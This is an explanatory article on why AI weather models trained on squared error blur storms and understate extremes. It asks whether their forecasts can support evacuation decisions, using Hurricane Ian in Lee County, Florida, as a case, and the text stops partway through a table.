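# Blurring in AI weather forecasts, and whether their uncertainty can support evacuation decisions

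## What an evacuation decision needs from a weather forecast

AI weather models are neural networks that learn from past weather records to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Weather services now run them alongside physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion numerically. Many AI weather models learned by minimising mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Such a model tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes, so its storms are smoother and weaker than real ones. Meteorologists call this loss of small-scale detail and peak values blurring.

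Officials evacuate people because of extremes, such as the strongest wind or the deepest water at a particular place. Blurring could therefore do a great deal of harm to an evacuation decision, even though it does little harm to a forecast of tomorrow's average temperature. Hurricanes are the best documented case. Researchers have studied AI forecasts much less as a basis for flood and wildfire evacuations.

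### Hurricane Ian, counted back from landfall

Hurricane Ian came ashore on Cayo Costa, a barrier island in Lee County on Florida's southwest coast, at 3:05 pm on 28 September 2022. Its maximum sustained wind was 130 knots, or about 150 mph. *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Ian* (Bucci, Alaka and colleagues, 2023) attributes 41 deaths in the United States to its storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes onto land. Thirty-six of those deaths were in Lee County.

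The deadline for leaving came well before Ian made landfall. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Arrival of Tropical-Storm-Force Winds Graphics* (2020), driving and boarding up houses become dangerous once sustained winds reach tropical-storm force (39 mph). The Center, the federal office that forecasts Atlantic hurricanes, says emergency managers use the arrival of these winds to decide when an evacuation must begin and end. Bucci and colleagues estimate that the winds reached the southwest coast at about 11 pm on Tuesday, 16 hours before landfall.

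Officials subtract from that hour the clearance time, which is the time needed to move everyone out of an evacuation zone. Florida's counties use the definition in the Statewide Regional Evacuation Study Program's *Clearance Time Scenarios*, under which clearance time runs from the evacuation order until the last evacuee has left the zone or reached a shelter inside the county. It includes the time people spend securing their homes, driving and sitting in traffic. Evacuees who are leaving the county may still be on the road when it ends.

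Florida labels its evacuation zones A to E, with Zone A flooding first. Lee County Emergency Management's *Evacuation Clearance Times for Lee County Explained* (2015) lists clearance times that rise from about 10 hours for Zone A to about 40 for Zone E, because residents of several zones may share the roads. Moving people out of Southwest Florida could take 89 hours. The table compares the county's times for the three lowest zones with the orders officials gave on Tuesday, as recorded in Lee County's *Hurricane Ian After-Action Report* (2023).

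| Zone | Clearance time (2015) | Latest order for winds at 11 pm Tuesday | Order given on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 10.5 hours | 12:30 pm Tuesday | 7:00 am |
| B | 13 to 14 hours | 9:00 am Tuesday | 7:00 am for parts, 8:45 am for the rest |
| C | 19 to 20 hours | 3:00 am Tuesday | 1:45 pm, for parts only |

By these figures, which were seven years old, the orders for Zones A and B left just enough time to evacuate, and the order for parts of Zone C came more than ten hours late. WGCU's *Did Lee County's "Just-in-Time" evacuation protocol for Hurricane Ian cost lives?* (2022) cites a 2020 regional study that estimated 36 hours to clear Zone A alone, with a population more than twice the county's 2015 count. To allow 36 hours, the county would have had to give the order by 11 am on Monday, 20 hours before it did. A Tampa Bay Times analysis, carried by the Miami Herald, also found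 that the orders in Lee and neighbouring Collier County came hours too late to meet worst-case clearance times. Lee County replied in its after-action report that the timing followed its existing plans and that traffic caused few problems. Light traffic is weak evidence that the orders came early enough, since it may also mean that many residents stayed at home.

Lee County's road network is unusually poor for its population, so its figures are at the high end. Plan Hillsborough (2022), the planning agency for the county around Tampa, projected that evacuating for a Category 3 hurricane (winds of 111 to 129 mph) would take 24 hours.

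### Odds for a place, by a deadline

Federal forecasters time their alerts with evacuations in mind. A hurricane watch means hurricane conditions are possible, and normally goes out about 48 hours before tropical-storm-force winds are likely to arrive. A hurricane warning means forecasters expect hurricane conditions, and the National Ocean Service's *What is the difference between a hurricane watch and a warning?* gives its lead time as 36 hours. Before 2010, both alerts went out 12 hours later than they do now. The National Hurricane Center was able to issue them earlier, giving people more time to evacuate, because it had halved the average error of its track forecasts (forecasts of a cyclone's path) over 15 years.

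Fort Myers, a mainland city in Lee County, got less notice than that. Its hurricane watch came about 30 hours before the winds arrived, and its hurricane warning about 18 hours before, at 5 am on Tuesday. The first evacuation order came two hours after the warning.

Bucci and colleagues found that errors in the official track forecasts for Ian up to 48 hours ahead were close to or below the five-year average. But Ian was moving roughly parallel to the coast, so a small change in heading could shift its landfall a long way. On Monday the official track pointed towards Tampa Bay. At a briefing that evening, meteorologists showed peak surge forecasts of 10 to 15 feet for the barrier islands of Pinellas County, beside Tampa Bay, and 4 to 7 feet for Lee County. By Wednesday the forecast for the Lee coast was 12 to 18 feet, and the surge warning for the coast farther north turned out to be a false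 alarm.

The county manager, Roger Desjarlais, told reporters on Tuesday that officials had considered ordering people out the day before, "but given the uncertainty of the path, the timing just wasn't right." In the order itself, Lee County (2022) declared that forecast errors made it impossible to predict Ian's track accurately as far ahead as the county's evacuation required. Much the same is true of most hurricanes that threaten a large population. An official who waits for the track to become clear will often miss the deadline, but can get a probability before then.

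The National Hurricane Center published such probabilities for Ian. At 11 am on Monday, 36 hours before the winds arrived, its *Hurricane Ian Wind Speed Probabilities Number 14* (2022) gave Fort Myers a 14% chance of hurricane-force wind within five days. The chance was 36% for Tampa and 39% for Venice, which lies between them. A single best track would have shown only that the centre would probably pass northwest of Fort Myers.

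The same bulletin gave a 15% chance that tropical-storm-force winds, which set the deadline, would start in Fort Myers by 8 pm on Tuesday, and a 52% chance that they would start by 8 am on Wednesday. The National Hurricane Center advises people with a low tolerance for risk to finish preparing by the "earliest reasonable" arrival time, before which the winds have at most a 10% chance of starting. For Fort Myers that time was before 8 pm on Tuesday, so a county that needed 36 hours to clear its lowest zone was already late when the bulletin came out.

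Lee County's emergency plan also used probabilities, at least as journalists have quoted it. CNN (2022) found a passage under which a 10% chance of six feet or more of water would indicate the need to evacuate the most vulnerable areas. Fox 4, a local television station, cited another trigger for Zone A, a 40% chance of four feet of surge. If those were the rules, uncertainty about the storm's path was a poor reason to wait, because the thresholds already allowed for it.

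The county had reason to be cautious, because evacuations are expensive and sometimes kill people. Daniel Noah, a National Weather Service meteorologist in Tampa Bay, estimated for WGCU that a fifth of the six million people who fled Hurricane Irma in 2017 did not need to. The probability of flooding at which officials should order an evacuation depends on how the harm from evacuating people compares with the harm from leaving them in the path of the water. Officials can apply that threshold reliably only if flooding happens about as often as the forecast probabilities indicate.

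### How the two kinds of model compute a forecast

Both kinds of model start with an estimate of the current temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at many heights, on a grid that covers the globe. A physics-based model uses the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how these values change in every grid cell over the next few minutes or less. It repeats this calculation hundreds or thousands of times to forecast a week ahead, which requires a supercomputer. Approximate formulas represent processes smaller than a grid cell, such as individual clouds.

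An AI weather model takes much longer steps and uses no such equations. During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at a past moment and predicts the state a few hours later, commonly six. A formula called the loss, often mean squared error, measures the gap between the prediction and the real later state, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the loss. Training repeats this many times over decades of past weather, after which the weights stay fixed. To make a forecast, the operator feeds in the current state, gets a prediction for six hours ahead, and feeds that back in as the next input. Twenty passes make a five-day forecast, which can take minutes or less on a single specialised chip.

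AI models need little computing power, which matters for evacuations because forecasters usually estimate probabilities by running a model many times. A small error in the starting estimate can grow until the same hurricane makes landfall in different counties in two runs. But more runs help only if they differ from one another as real outcomes could.

### Terms for judging uncertain forecasts

Mean squared error (MSE) penalizes large misses heavily. Suppose one model misses the peak wind in two storms by 20 knots each time. Its MSE is (400 + 400) / 2 = 400. Another model misses by 10 knots and then by 30. Its average miss is also 20 knots, but its MSE is (100 + 900) / 2 = 500. A model that lacks information about where a storm will go can therefore lower its MSE by avoiding forecasts that risk a large miss, which is the underlying cause of blurring.

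A deterministic forecast is a single forecast with no stated uncertainty, such as "peak wind in the town on Wednesday, 30 knots." An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, called members, meant to sample the possible outcomes. For example, an ensemble for that town might have ten members. In eight, the hurricane passes offshore and the town's peak wind is 30 knots. In the other two, the hurricane hits the town with 100-knot winds. If the members are equally likely, the chance of hurricane-force wind (64 knots or more) is 20%.

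The ensemble mean is the average of the members, here (8 × 30 + 2 × 100) / 10 = 44 knots. No member predicts 44 knots, and an official who saw only the mean would prepare for a tropical storm. A map of the mean looks smooth even when every member is sharp, because averaging spreads one intense storm over all the places where it might be.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If forecasters give a 20% chance of hurricane-force wind on 100 occasions, the wind should come on about 20 of them. If it comes on 40, anyone who relied on the forecasts ran twice the risk they had accepted. A single storm can seldom show whether the probabilities are calibrated. Hurricane-force winds struck the Fort Myers area during Ian (a weather station in nearby Iona recorded 94 knots), but an event with a 14% chance should happen about one time in seven, so Monday's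 14% forecast may still have been sound.

Officials deciding whether to evacuate need probabilities that are sharp as well as calibrated. Probabilities are sharper the further they move from the long-run average towards 0% or 100%, but sharp probabilities that are not calibrated give false confidence. Suppose one in ten storms that threaten a coast brings hurricane-force wind. A forecaster who says "10%" before every storm is calibrated but gives officials no help in telling the storms apart. Another forecaster says "50%" before 20 storms out of 100 and "0%" before the other 80, and the wind comes in ten of the 20. This forecaster is also calibrated, and officials can act on the difference between the two groups of storms.

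Meteorologists check calibration across the whole range of probabilities with a reliability diagram, which has the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If the event followed only 50 of 100 forecasts of 70%, the point falls below the diagonal, which means the stated probability was too high. Each point needs many cases, because even with perfect calibration, ten forecasts of 20% will be followed by no events about one time in nine. Damaging hurricane landfalls are rare, so enough cases are hard to collect.

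The spread/skill ratio is a quicker check on an ensemble. It divides the spread of the members around their mean by the typical error of that mean, over many forecasts. If members typically lie 60 nautical miles from the mean storm position, and the mean typically misses by 100 nautical miles, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident, and storms will too often strike places that few members predicted they would hit. If the ratio is above 1, the ensemble overstates the uncertainty, and officials may evacuate more of the coast than necessary. A ratio of 1 is a good sign but doesn't prove the ensemble is calibrated, because too little spread in some storms can offset too much in others.

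A blurred AI forecast resembles an ensemble mean without its members. From the town's 44 knots alone, an official can't tell whether there is a 20% chance of catastrophe or the storm will almost certainly bring 44-knot winds. Still, forecasts tend to blur most where the outcome is least certain, so the blur might contain some usable information about the odds. Can a blurred forecast itself express uncertainty? And can AI forecasts of any kind, including ensembles from models trained in other ways, express it well enough and early enough for officials to base an evacuation order on them?

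## Theory: why squared error rewards a blurred forecast

### Two towns and one storm

Suppose a storm will hit one of two coastal towns, A or B, with equal odds. The town it hits will get 100-knot winds and the other will get 20-knot winds. A forecaster who knows only these odds has to give a single wind speed for each town.

A forecast of 60 knots at both towns misses by 40 knots at each, whichever way the storm goes, so its mean squared error (MSE) is 40² = 1,600. The forecaster could instead pick one town and forecast 100 knots there and 20 at the other. This forecast has an MSE of 0 if the storm hits the chosen town, but if it hits the other, the forecast misses by 80 knots at both and the MSE is 80² = 6,400. Each outcome happens half the time, so the average MSE is 3,200, twice that of the 60-knot forecast.

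Forecasting 60 knots for both towns gives the lowest expected squared error. If the forecast for a town is f, its expected squared error is (f − 60)² + 1,600. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the average outcome, and it is zero when f is 60. The 1,600 comes from the storm's unpredictability and is the same for every forecast. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that squared error always splits into a part that depends on the forecast and a minimum that no forecast using the same information can go below. A neural network trained on thousands of such cases with MSE as its loss will therefore move towards forecasting 60 knots, even though neither town can get a 60-knot wind.

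The winning forecast shows no hurricane-force wind (64 knots or more) anywhere, yet each town faces a 50% chance of it. An official can't work back from the map to the odds. If both towns were certain to get 60 knots, the best forecast would be the same map, and the chance of hurricane-force wind would be zero. An 80% chance of 70 knots with a 20% chance of 20 knots also averages 60. A mean of 60 knots is compatible with any chance of hurricane-force wind from zero to about 94%. A higher chance would push the mean above 60 even if the wind were zero in every other case.

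Scoring forecasts by absolute error, the size of the miss, does not solve the problem. The best forecast is then the median, which the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. In the earlier ten-member ensemble with a mean of 44 knots, the median is only 30, which gives no sign of the hurricane.

### How much to weaken an imperfect forecast

*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives how large a skilful but imperfect forecast's departures from normal conditions should be to minimise squared error. The derivation uses units that make the truth's typical departure (its standard deviation) equal to 1. The forecast's typical departure is its amplitude, a, and the correlation between forecast and truth is ρ. A correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

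The squared difference between a forecast X and the truth Y expands to X² + Y² − 2XY. On average X² equals a², Y² equals 1 and XY equals aρ, so

MSE = a² + 1 − 2aρ = (a − ρ)² + (1 − ρ²).

The second form shows that the error is smallest when the amplitude equals the correlation, where it is 1 − ρ². For ρ = 0.6, a forecast with amplitude 0.6 has an error of 0.36 + 1 − 0.72 = 0.64. A forecast with the same correlation and a realistic amplitude of 1 has an error of 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.80. Both contain the same information about when and where the weather will depart from normal, but the first has an error one-fifth lower because it shrinks every departure by 40%.

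| Correlation with the truth | Amplitude with least error | Share of natural variance kept | MSE at that amplitude | MSE at full amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 9% | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

In the bottom row the forecast has no skill, and the best policy is to predict normal conditions every day. A model that kept producing realistic weather would have twice the squared error of that policy, so its root-mean-square error would be √2 (about 1.41) times as large. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, trace this factor to a 1974 derivation by Leith. Even a perfect model that issues single forecasts ends up with √2 times the error of a perfect ensemble's mean. They concluded that any model with a better single-forecast score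 at long lead times achieves it by artificially reducing variance, and so underestimates the chance of unlikely events.

The effect can move a forecast across a warning threshold. Suppose peak winds at a town average 30 knots when a storm is nearby, with a standard deviation of 20 knots. A full-amplitude forecast of 70 knots is two standard deviations above average. With ρ = 0.6, the forecast with the least error is 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 54 knots, which is below hurricane force.

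The 54-knot forecast is correct on average, because the real wind would average 54 knots over many occasions when the full-amplitude model predicted 70. A forecast of the mean is calibrated when it equals the average outcome that follows it, a condition that *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) uses to split squared error into its parts. Only the blurred forecast meets this condition. But officials need calibrated probabilities of dangerous wind, which a forecast can fail to provide even when it is right on average.

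### Why small features suffer most

Blurring weakens some features of a weather map more than others. Any weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths. Meteorologists label these waves by wavenumber, roughly the number that fit around the Earth, so wavenumber 100 corresponds to a wavelength of about 400 km. The power spectral density at a wavenumber is the map's variance at that scale. Coherence is the correlation between forecast and truth at that scale alone.

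Because squared errors at different scales simply add up, Subich and colleagues could apply the same formula to each one. Writing P for the power spectral density of the forecast or the truth and C for the coherence, the total is

MSE = sum over all wavenumbers of [P(forecast) + P(truth) − 2 × √(P(forecast) × P(truth)) × C].

At each wavenumber, the error is smallest when √(P(forecast) / P(truth)) = C. The left side is the ratio of the forecast's amplitude to the true amplitude, so the rule from the single-variable case holds separately at every scale.

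Coherence falls faster for small features than for large ones. Suppose that three days ahead, coherence is 0.95 for waves 4,000 km long and 0.3 for waves 200 km long. The forecast with the least squared error keeps 95% of the long waves' amplitude and 30% of the short waves', which leaves 9% of the short waves' variance. Currents thousands of kilometres across steer a hurricane, but its strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye. A model can therefore predict a hurricane's track well and its winds badly, which is how Subich and colleagues explain the strengths and weaknesses of AI hurricane forecasts.

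They also observed this rule while training a coarse version of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They followed its forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km above the ground, at a wavelength of 400 km. After a short initial adjustment, the amplitude and the coherence stayed close together. The network first smoothed away features of this size, evidently because smoothing is easier to learn than prediction, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. When training moved on to forecasts of up to three days, the longer forecasts became smoother again.

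Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, proved a matching result for any model that minimises squared error, whatever its internal design. At each scale, the variance missing from the ideal forecast equals the variance that is unpredictable from the starting state. They then compared ten AI models with reality. The seven trained to minimise squared error all lost small-scale energy as the forecasts lengthened. Their forecasts had less than half the real energy at wavelengths near 500 km by day five, and near 1,300 km by day 15. The three trained with other loss functions kept their small-scale energy, though one had too much. These results support the predicted pattern more strongly than the exact equality, which can't be tested without separately measuring the unpredictable variance.

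Blur also has sources other than the loss. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), a study of the regional AI model HRRRCast, argues that changing the training objective isn't enough to recover the structure of thunderstorms, in part because models that step forward an hour or more at a time cannot follow the storms. Nor does squared error always produce blur. Diffusion models use it to learn to remove noise from a random starting field, and their forecasts are sharp.

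### The double penalty

Meteorologists knew about this effect long before AI weather models, because it distorts the scores of physics-based forecasts. If a forecast puts a storm of the right strength in the wrong place, squared error counts the mistake both where the storm struck and where the forecast put it, which meteorologists call the double penalty.

In the two-town example, a forecast that puts the storm at the wrong town has an MSE of 6,400. A forecast of no storm, with 20 knots at both towns, is wrong only at the town the storm hits, so its MSE is 3,200. Even when a hurricane is certain to come, leaving it out of the forecast gives half the MSE of putting it at the wrong town.

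The penalty depends on how large the displacement is compared with the feature. Garg and colleagues calculated it for a simple wave of height A and wavelength L that the forecast shifts by a distance d. The mean squared error is A² × [1 − cos(2πd/L)]. Leaving the wave out gives an error of A²/2, so a full-strength wave scores better only if it is within a sixth of a wavelength of the right place. That limit is 500 km for a wave 3,000 km long and 50 km for one 300 km long. Garg and colleagues put the threshold at about half a wavelength, but that does not follow from their formula.

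Their formula also shows that a 50 km displacement produces about 1,300 times as much squared error for a wave 200 km long as for one 8,000 km long with the same height. They give a figure of 1,600, which comes from an approximation that holds only for small displacements.

Real track errors easily exceed these limits. Subich and colleagues report that GraphCast's five-day forecast for Hurricane Ian placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position, which they call reasonable. But 125 km is more than a sixth of any wavelength below 750 km. With that much displacement, leaving out all detail finer than 750 km, including the hurricane's whole core, gives a lower squared error than showing it at full strength. While the displacement d is small relative to the wavelength L, multiplying each wave's strength by cos(2πd/L) gives the lowest squared error. This factor is also the correlation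 between the shifted wave and the real one.

Developers who try to restore the detail face the same problem. *3DTCR* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs the inner structure of tropical cyclones from AI forecasts. If the forecast puts the storm in the wrong place, the loss penalises even a realistic reconstruction twice, once for showing the storm where it wasn't and once for missing it where it was. The developers therefore aligned the storm centres during the final stage of training.

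The double penalty also affects comparisons between models. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the effective resolution of AI weather models* that smoother forecasts get better squared-error scores because they avoid the double penalty, especially at long lead times. The researchers proposed rescaling forecasts to the same smoothness before ranking them. Without that step, an AI model's good score may partly reflect blur, which makes the model less useful for judging a hurricane's peak winds.

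### Winds that cancel

The examples so far average wind speeds, which are never negative. AI weather models usually predict wind as two components, eastward and northward. Each can be positive or negative, so averaging them can distort the forecast more than averaging speeds does.

Air circulates anticlockwise around a hurricane in the northern hemisphere, so the wind at a town blows towards the north if the eye passes just west of it and towards the south if the eye passes just east. Suppose the two paths are equally likely and either would bring 100-knot winds. The northward component is +100 knots in one case and −100 in the other, so its mean is zero. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is this mean, so it shows calm air at the town even though a 100-knot wind is certain.

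If a background current adds 10 knots towards the north, the two values become +110 and −90, and the mean is 10. The average keeps the broad flow that carries the storm and cancels the storm's own circulation. In practice the eye could pass at many distances from the town, so the cancellation is only partial and leaves a wide, weak swirl. Pressure doesn't cancel this way, because it falls around the eye wherever the eye goes. The average therefore still contains a low, but a broader and shallower one than in any real hurricane.

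The same thing happens in a much simpler fluid. *Wind and boundary layers in Rayleigh-Benard convection. I* (2007) simulates a fluid heated from below, which turns over in a large circulation. The circulation appears in a different place in each simulation, so the plain average over the simulations has no mean wind. When the researchers shifted the simulations to line up the circulations before averaging, the wind reappeared. MSE compares forecast and truth point by point on a fixed map, without any such shift.

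### Which average a trained model follows

In these examples, the forecaster predicts the hour of interest in a single step. An AI weather model usually reaches day five by repeating a short step, and the average it approximates depends on how far ahead it was trained to predict.

Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues argue that a model with unlimited capacity and perfect training would minimise squared error by predicting the mean of many possible futures. The starting state is only an estimate, and many slightly different real atmospheres could lie behind it, each with its own future. The training data contain examples of these futures, but nothing in the starting state distinguishes them. *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models*, a poster version of the argument, notes that an ensemble from a physics-based model can approximate the range of futures, and that waves too unpredictable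 to line up across these futures cancel in the mean.

Their conclusion applies only to the range of lead times covered by the training loss. Within that range, a perfectly trained model follows the mean of the possible outcomes. Selz, Allen and colleagues (2026) say in a newer version of the work, *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models*, that it does so "approximately."

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes large differences in the range of lead times that models are trained on. Pangu-Weather uses separate networks, each trained on a single step of 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours. Aurora's final training covered two six-hour steps, and GraphCast's covered three days. If a county must order an evacuation 36 hours before the winds arrive, that lead time is within GraphCast's range, so the argument implies that GraphCast's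 forecast will be close to the mean. The argument doesn't cover Pangu-Weather and Aurora forecasts at 36 hours, which is beyond their training range.

Outside that range, repeated short steps need not add up to the true mean. A storm might approach a place where the steering currents divide, so that it will go to town A if its centre passes west of a certain line and to town B if it passes east. In six hours, the centre is equally likely to be 30 km west of the line or 10 km east of it. The average position is 10 km west, and a model trained to minimise six-hour error will put the storm there, slightly smeared. The model then starts its next step from this forecast, and every later step carries the storm towards A. Its five-day forecast shows 100 knots at A and 20 at B, although the true five-day mean is 60 knots at each.

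The two results differ because one comes from averaging the possible states and then moving forward, and the other from moving each state forward and then averaging. They would agree if a small change in the starting state always had a proportional effect, but the atmosphere does not behave like that. In this case the forecast looks sharp and suggests little uncertainty, even though town B faces a 50% chance of a hurricane. In other cases, smoothing builds up over many steps and the forecast storm is too weak. The amount of blur in a five-day forecast from a model trained on short steps is therefore an unreliable guide to five-day uncertainty.

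Developers can extend the range by letting the model run several steps before they compute the loss. *AICON* (2026) describes this method for the German Weather Service's AI model. After training on 24-hour forecasts of eight three-hour steps, a coarse version had lower errors than the service's physics-based model for most upper-air variables in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. But it showed clear signs of having lost effective resolution, the smallest scale at which a model keeps a realistic amount of variation. The developers dropped multi-step training when they trained the full-resolution model.

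Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, proved that for a model that can include randomness, the expected squared error at any lead time is the sum of the mismatch between the model's mean and the true mean, the spread of the model's own forecasts, and a constant. Spread can therefore only add to the error. If a model chose town A or B at random, with exactly the right odds, its mean would match the true mean, but its spread would add 1,600 to the error, for a total of 3,200. Training on squared error thus leads even a model with a source of randomness to ignore it.

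At very long lead times, the starting state no longer helps predict the weather, so the true mean approaches the climatological average, the normal conditions for the place. Training on long forecasts therefore pushes the later steps towards a featureless map. The network uses the same weights at every step, so the damping also affects the early steps, and penalising errors in next week's forecast could blur tomorrow's.

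Brolly tested the idea on an idealised turbulent flow that resembles large-scale motion in the atmosphere and ocean. A coarse physics-based model simulated the flow, and a neural network corrected for the small eddies that the model could not resolve. One version of the network was deterministic and was trained to minimise the distance between its forecast and the true flow. The other had the same structure plus a random input, and its loss scored the whole distribution of its forecasts. Brolly trained both over time windows of different lengths and ran them for 100 simulated years.

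Deterministic networks trained on windows shorter than four days made the simulation unstable. Those trained on longer windows were stable but too smooth. The best of them, with a window of about 24 days, still had too little energy at scales below roughly 25 km. The best version with random input reproduced the energy almost exactly, with about a fifteenth of the error. The flow is far simpler than real weather, but the comparison makes the architecture an unlikely cause of the blur.

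For real forecasts the evidence is mixed. Csontos, Leelőssy and Varga (2026), in *Quantification of 6-hour precipitation field smoothing in deterministic Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasts*, tested Selz's argument on rainfall from AIFS, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They measured how much they had to smooth real rainfall to match the sharpness of the forecast, and compared the result with an ensemble mean. Over the training period the two agreed outside the tropics, where large weather systems bring most of the rain, but not at all in the tropics, where rain comes mainly from convection. Hurricanes form in the tropics and draw their energy from convection, so they are the kind of weather for which it is least safe to assume that a blurred forecast is the ensemble mean.

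### What a blurred forecast can tell an official

Blur carries some information about uncertainty. In a well-trained model, the remaining strength at each scale approximates the coherence, so comparing many forecasts with reality shows roughly which scales the model could not predict. Garg and colleagues' results give a forecaster reason to distrust any detail finer than about 500 km at day five. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review of the field, argues that this filtering helps models predict large-scale weather well and remain stable over many steps, so it isn't necessarily a defect.

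From a single blurred map, a forecaster can't tell a weak hurricane from a strong one whose position is uncertain, because the map doesn't show how strong the storm would be if its position were certain.

Forecasters can still get a probability from a single number if they have a record of what followed similar forecasts. If the errors always followed the same bell curve, the real wind in the town with a forecast of 54 knots would vary around that value with a standard deviation of 16 knots, and the chance of hurricane-force wind would be about 27%. To compare AI and physics-based models fairly, *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) turns their single-valued forecasts into probabilities with a more flexible statistical method, isotonic distributional regression. Both methods rely on the record of past errors. If they use only that record and the forecast wind speed, they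 give every forecast of 54 knots the same probability, whether the storm's path is nearly certain or two paths are equally likely.

Even a correct probability for each town doesn't show how likely the towns are to be hit together. The two-town storm hits exactly one of them. A wider storm might hit both or, with equal probability, turn out to sea and hit neither. With either storm, each town faces a 50% chance of 100 knots, and the map shows 60 knots at both. For the first storm, the region should prepare shelters and rescue crews for one town without knowing which. For the second, it might need them in both towns at once, and neither town could count on help from the other.

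## Measurements: how much AI models understate storms, and why

In theory, training on squared error removes fine detail first, and removes more of it as the forecast gets longer. Researchers have checked this by measuring how much detail remains in whole forecast maps, and by following individual storms and comparing the forecast winds and pressures with the real ones. The two results can differ, because a map may hold a normal amount of detail overall while its hurricanes are too weak.

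How much a model appears to understate a storm depends on which record of the storm it is compared with. Most AI weather models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. ERA5 combines old observations with a physics-based model on a grid with points about 31 km apart, and many studies treat it as the truth. A better reference for tropical cyclones is IBTrACS, an archive of forecasting agencies' best estimates of each storm's position, central pressure and maximum sustained wind.

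### From a power spectrum to an effective resolution

To measure blur, researchers take a forecast map, such as wind speed five days ahead, and calculate its variance at each wavenumber. Averaging the results over many forecasts gives the power spectrum, which they divide by the same spectrum for the real weather. A ratio of 1 at a given wavenumber means the forecasts have a realistic amount of variation at that scale. A ratio of 0.25 means the forecast waves are half as high as they should be.

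The effective resolution is the wavelength at which this ratio crosses a chosen threshold. If the threshold is half the real variance, and the ratio reaches it at wavenumber 60, the effective resolution is the Earth's circumference divided by 60, or about 670 km. A typical AI model has grid points 28 km apart, so its grid could in principle represent waves as short as 55 km. Physics-based models also have an effective resolution coarser than their grid, but this comes from their numerical methods rather than a training loss.

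Published figures are hard to compare, partly because researchers choose different thresholds and some quote half a wavelength instead of a full one. For example, the course slides *Machine Learning for Model Error Estimation and Prediction* (Bonavita, 2024) give about 400 km for wavenumber 50, although a full wave at that wavenumber is 800 km long.

A model can also have too much fine detail. When Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast with a different loss, its long forecasts had more small-scale energy than the real atmosphere. They set the effective resolution at the scale where the forecast's energy rose above the atmosphere's, near wavenumber 250, or 160 km. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a set of tests for physical consistency, found a similar excess in FuXi, a model from Fudan University, and suggested it might be grid-scale noise. In the same tests, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather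 had lost fine-scale energy by days five and ten, while the spectrum of the IFS, the European Centre's physics-based model, stayed stable.

A power spectrum measures how much detail a map contains, but not whether the detail is in the right place. It also measures hurricanes poorly, because they are too small and rare to affect a global average much. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations.

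### The first measurements

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023), by Massimo Bonavita of the European Centre, is an early analysis of Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI model. It uses forecasts started every three days from October 2018 to March 2019. The spectra of the IFS forecasts stayed close to ERA5 down to wavelengths of about 200 km and hardly changed as the forecasts lengthened. Pangu-Weather's forecasts already had too little energy at 500 to 700 km, and the largest further loss came within the first 24 hours.

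Three days ahead, the AI model Pangu-Weather and the physics-based IFS produced similar-looking forecasts on ordinary weather maps. They differed clearly on Typhoon Doksuri, which struck the Philippines, Taiwan and China in July 2023. The lower a cyclone's central pressure, the stronger the storm. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather forecast a shallow low of 986 hectopascals (hPa), while the IFS forecast a typhoon of 957 hPa. The actual pressure was 944 hPa, so both forecasts were too weak, Pangu-Weather's by 42 hPa and the IFS's by 13 hPa.

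Bonavita then extended the analysis to GraphCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet. The journal version, *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2024), concluded that none of the three could properly reproduce weather systems smaller than the large highs and lows on a weather map.

He also tested how much of the AI models' good scores came from blur, and described the test in a workshop talk, *On the potential and limitations of ML forecast models* (2024). He measured how much variance an AI model kept at each scale compared with the IFS, smoothed the IFS forecasts to match, and scored them again. Smoothing made little difference for temperature and the height of pressure surfaces, but he concluded that "intelligent smoothing" largely explained the AI models' skill for wind and humidity.

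### A winter of storms outside the tropics

The largest storm-by-storm comparison of deterministic AI models covers the cyclones that bring winter gales to Europe and North America. In *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) ran seven AI models and the IFS once a day from October 2023 to March 2024, producing 183 ten-day forecasts from each. An automatic tracker found 1,008 cyclones in the European Centre's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather on a grid of about 9 km. The researchers matched the forecast storms to these cyclones and compared the strongest wind within 6 degrees of each storm's centre and the lowest pressure within 5 degrees.

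Most of the AI models forecast storm tracks about as well as the IFS, and two of them, FuXi and the European Centre's own AIFS, did better between days four and eight. But all seven underestimated peak winds, starting with the first six-hour step, a bias the IFS forecasts did not have.

| Model | Peak-wind error at day 10 | Central pressure too high at day 10 by |
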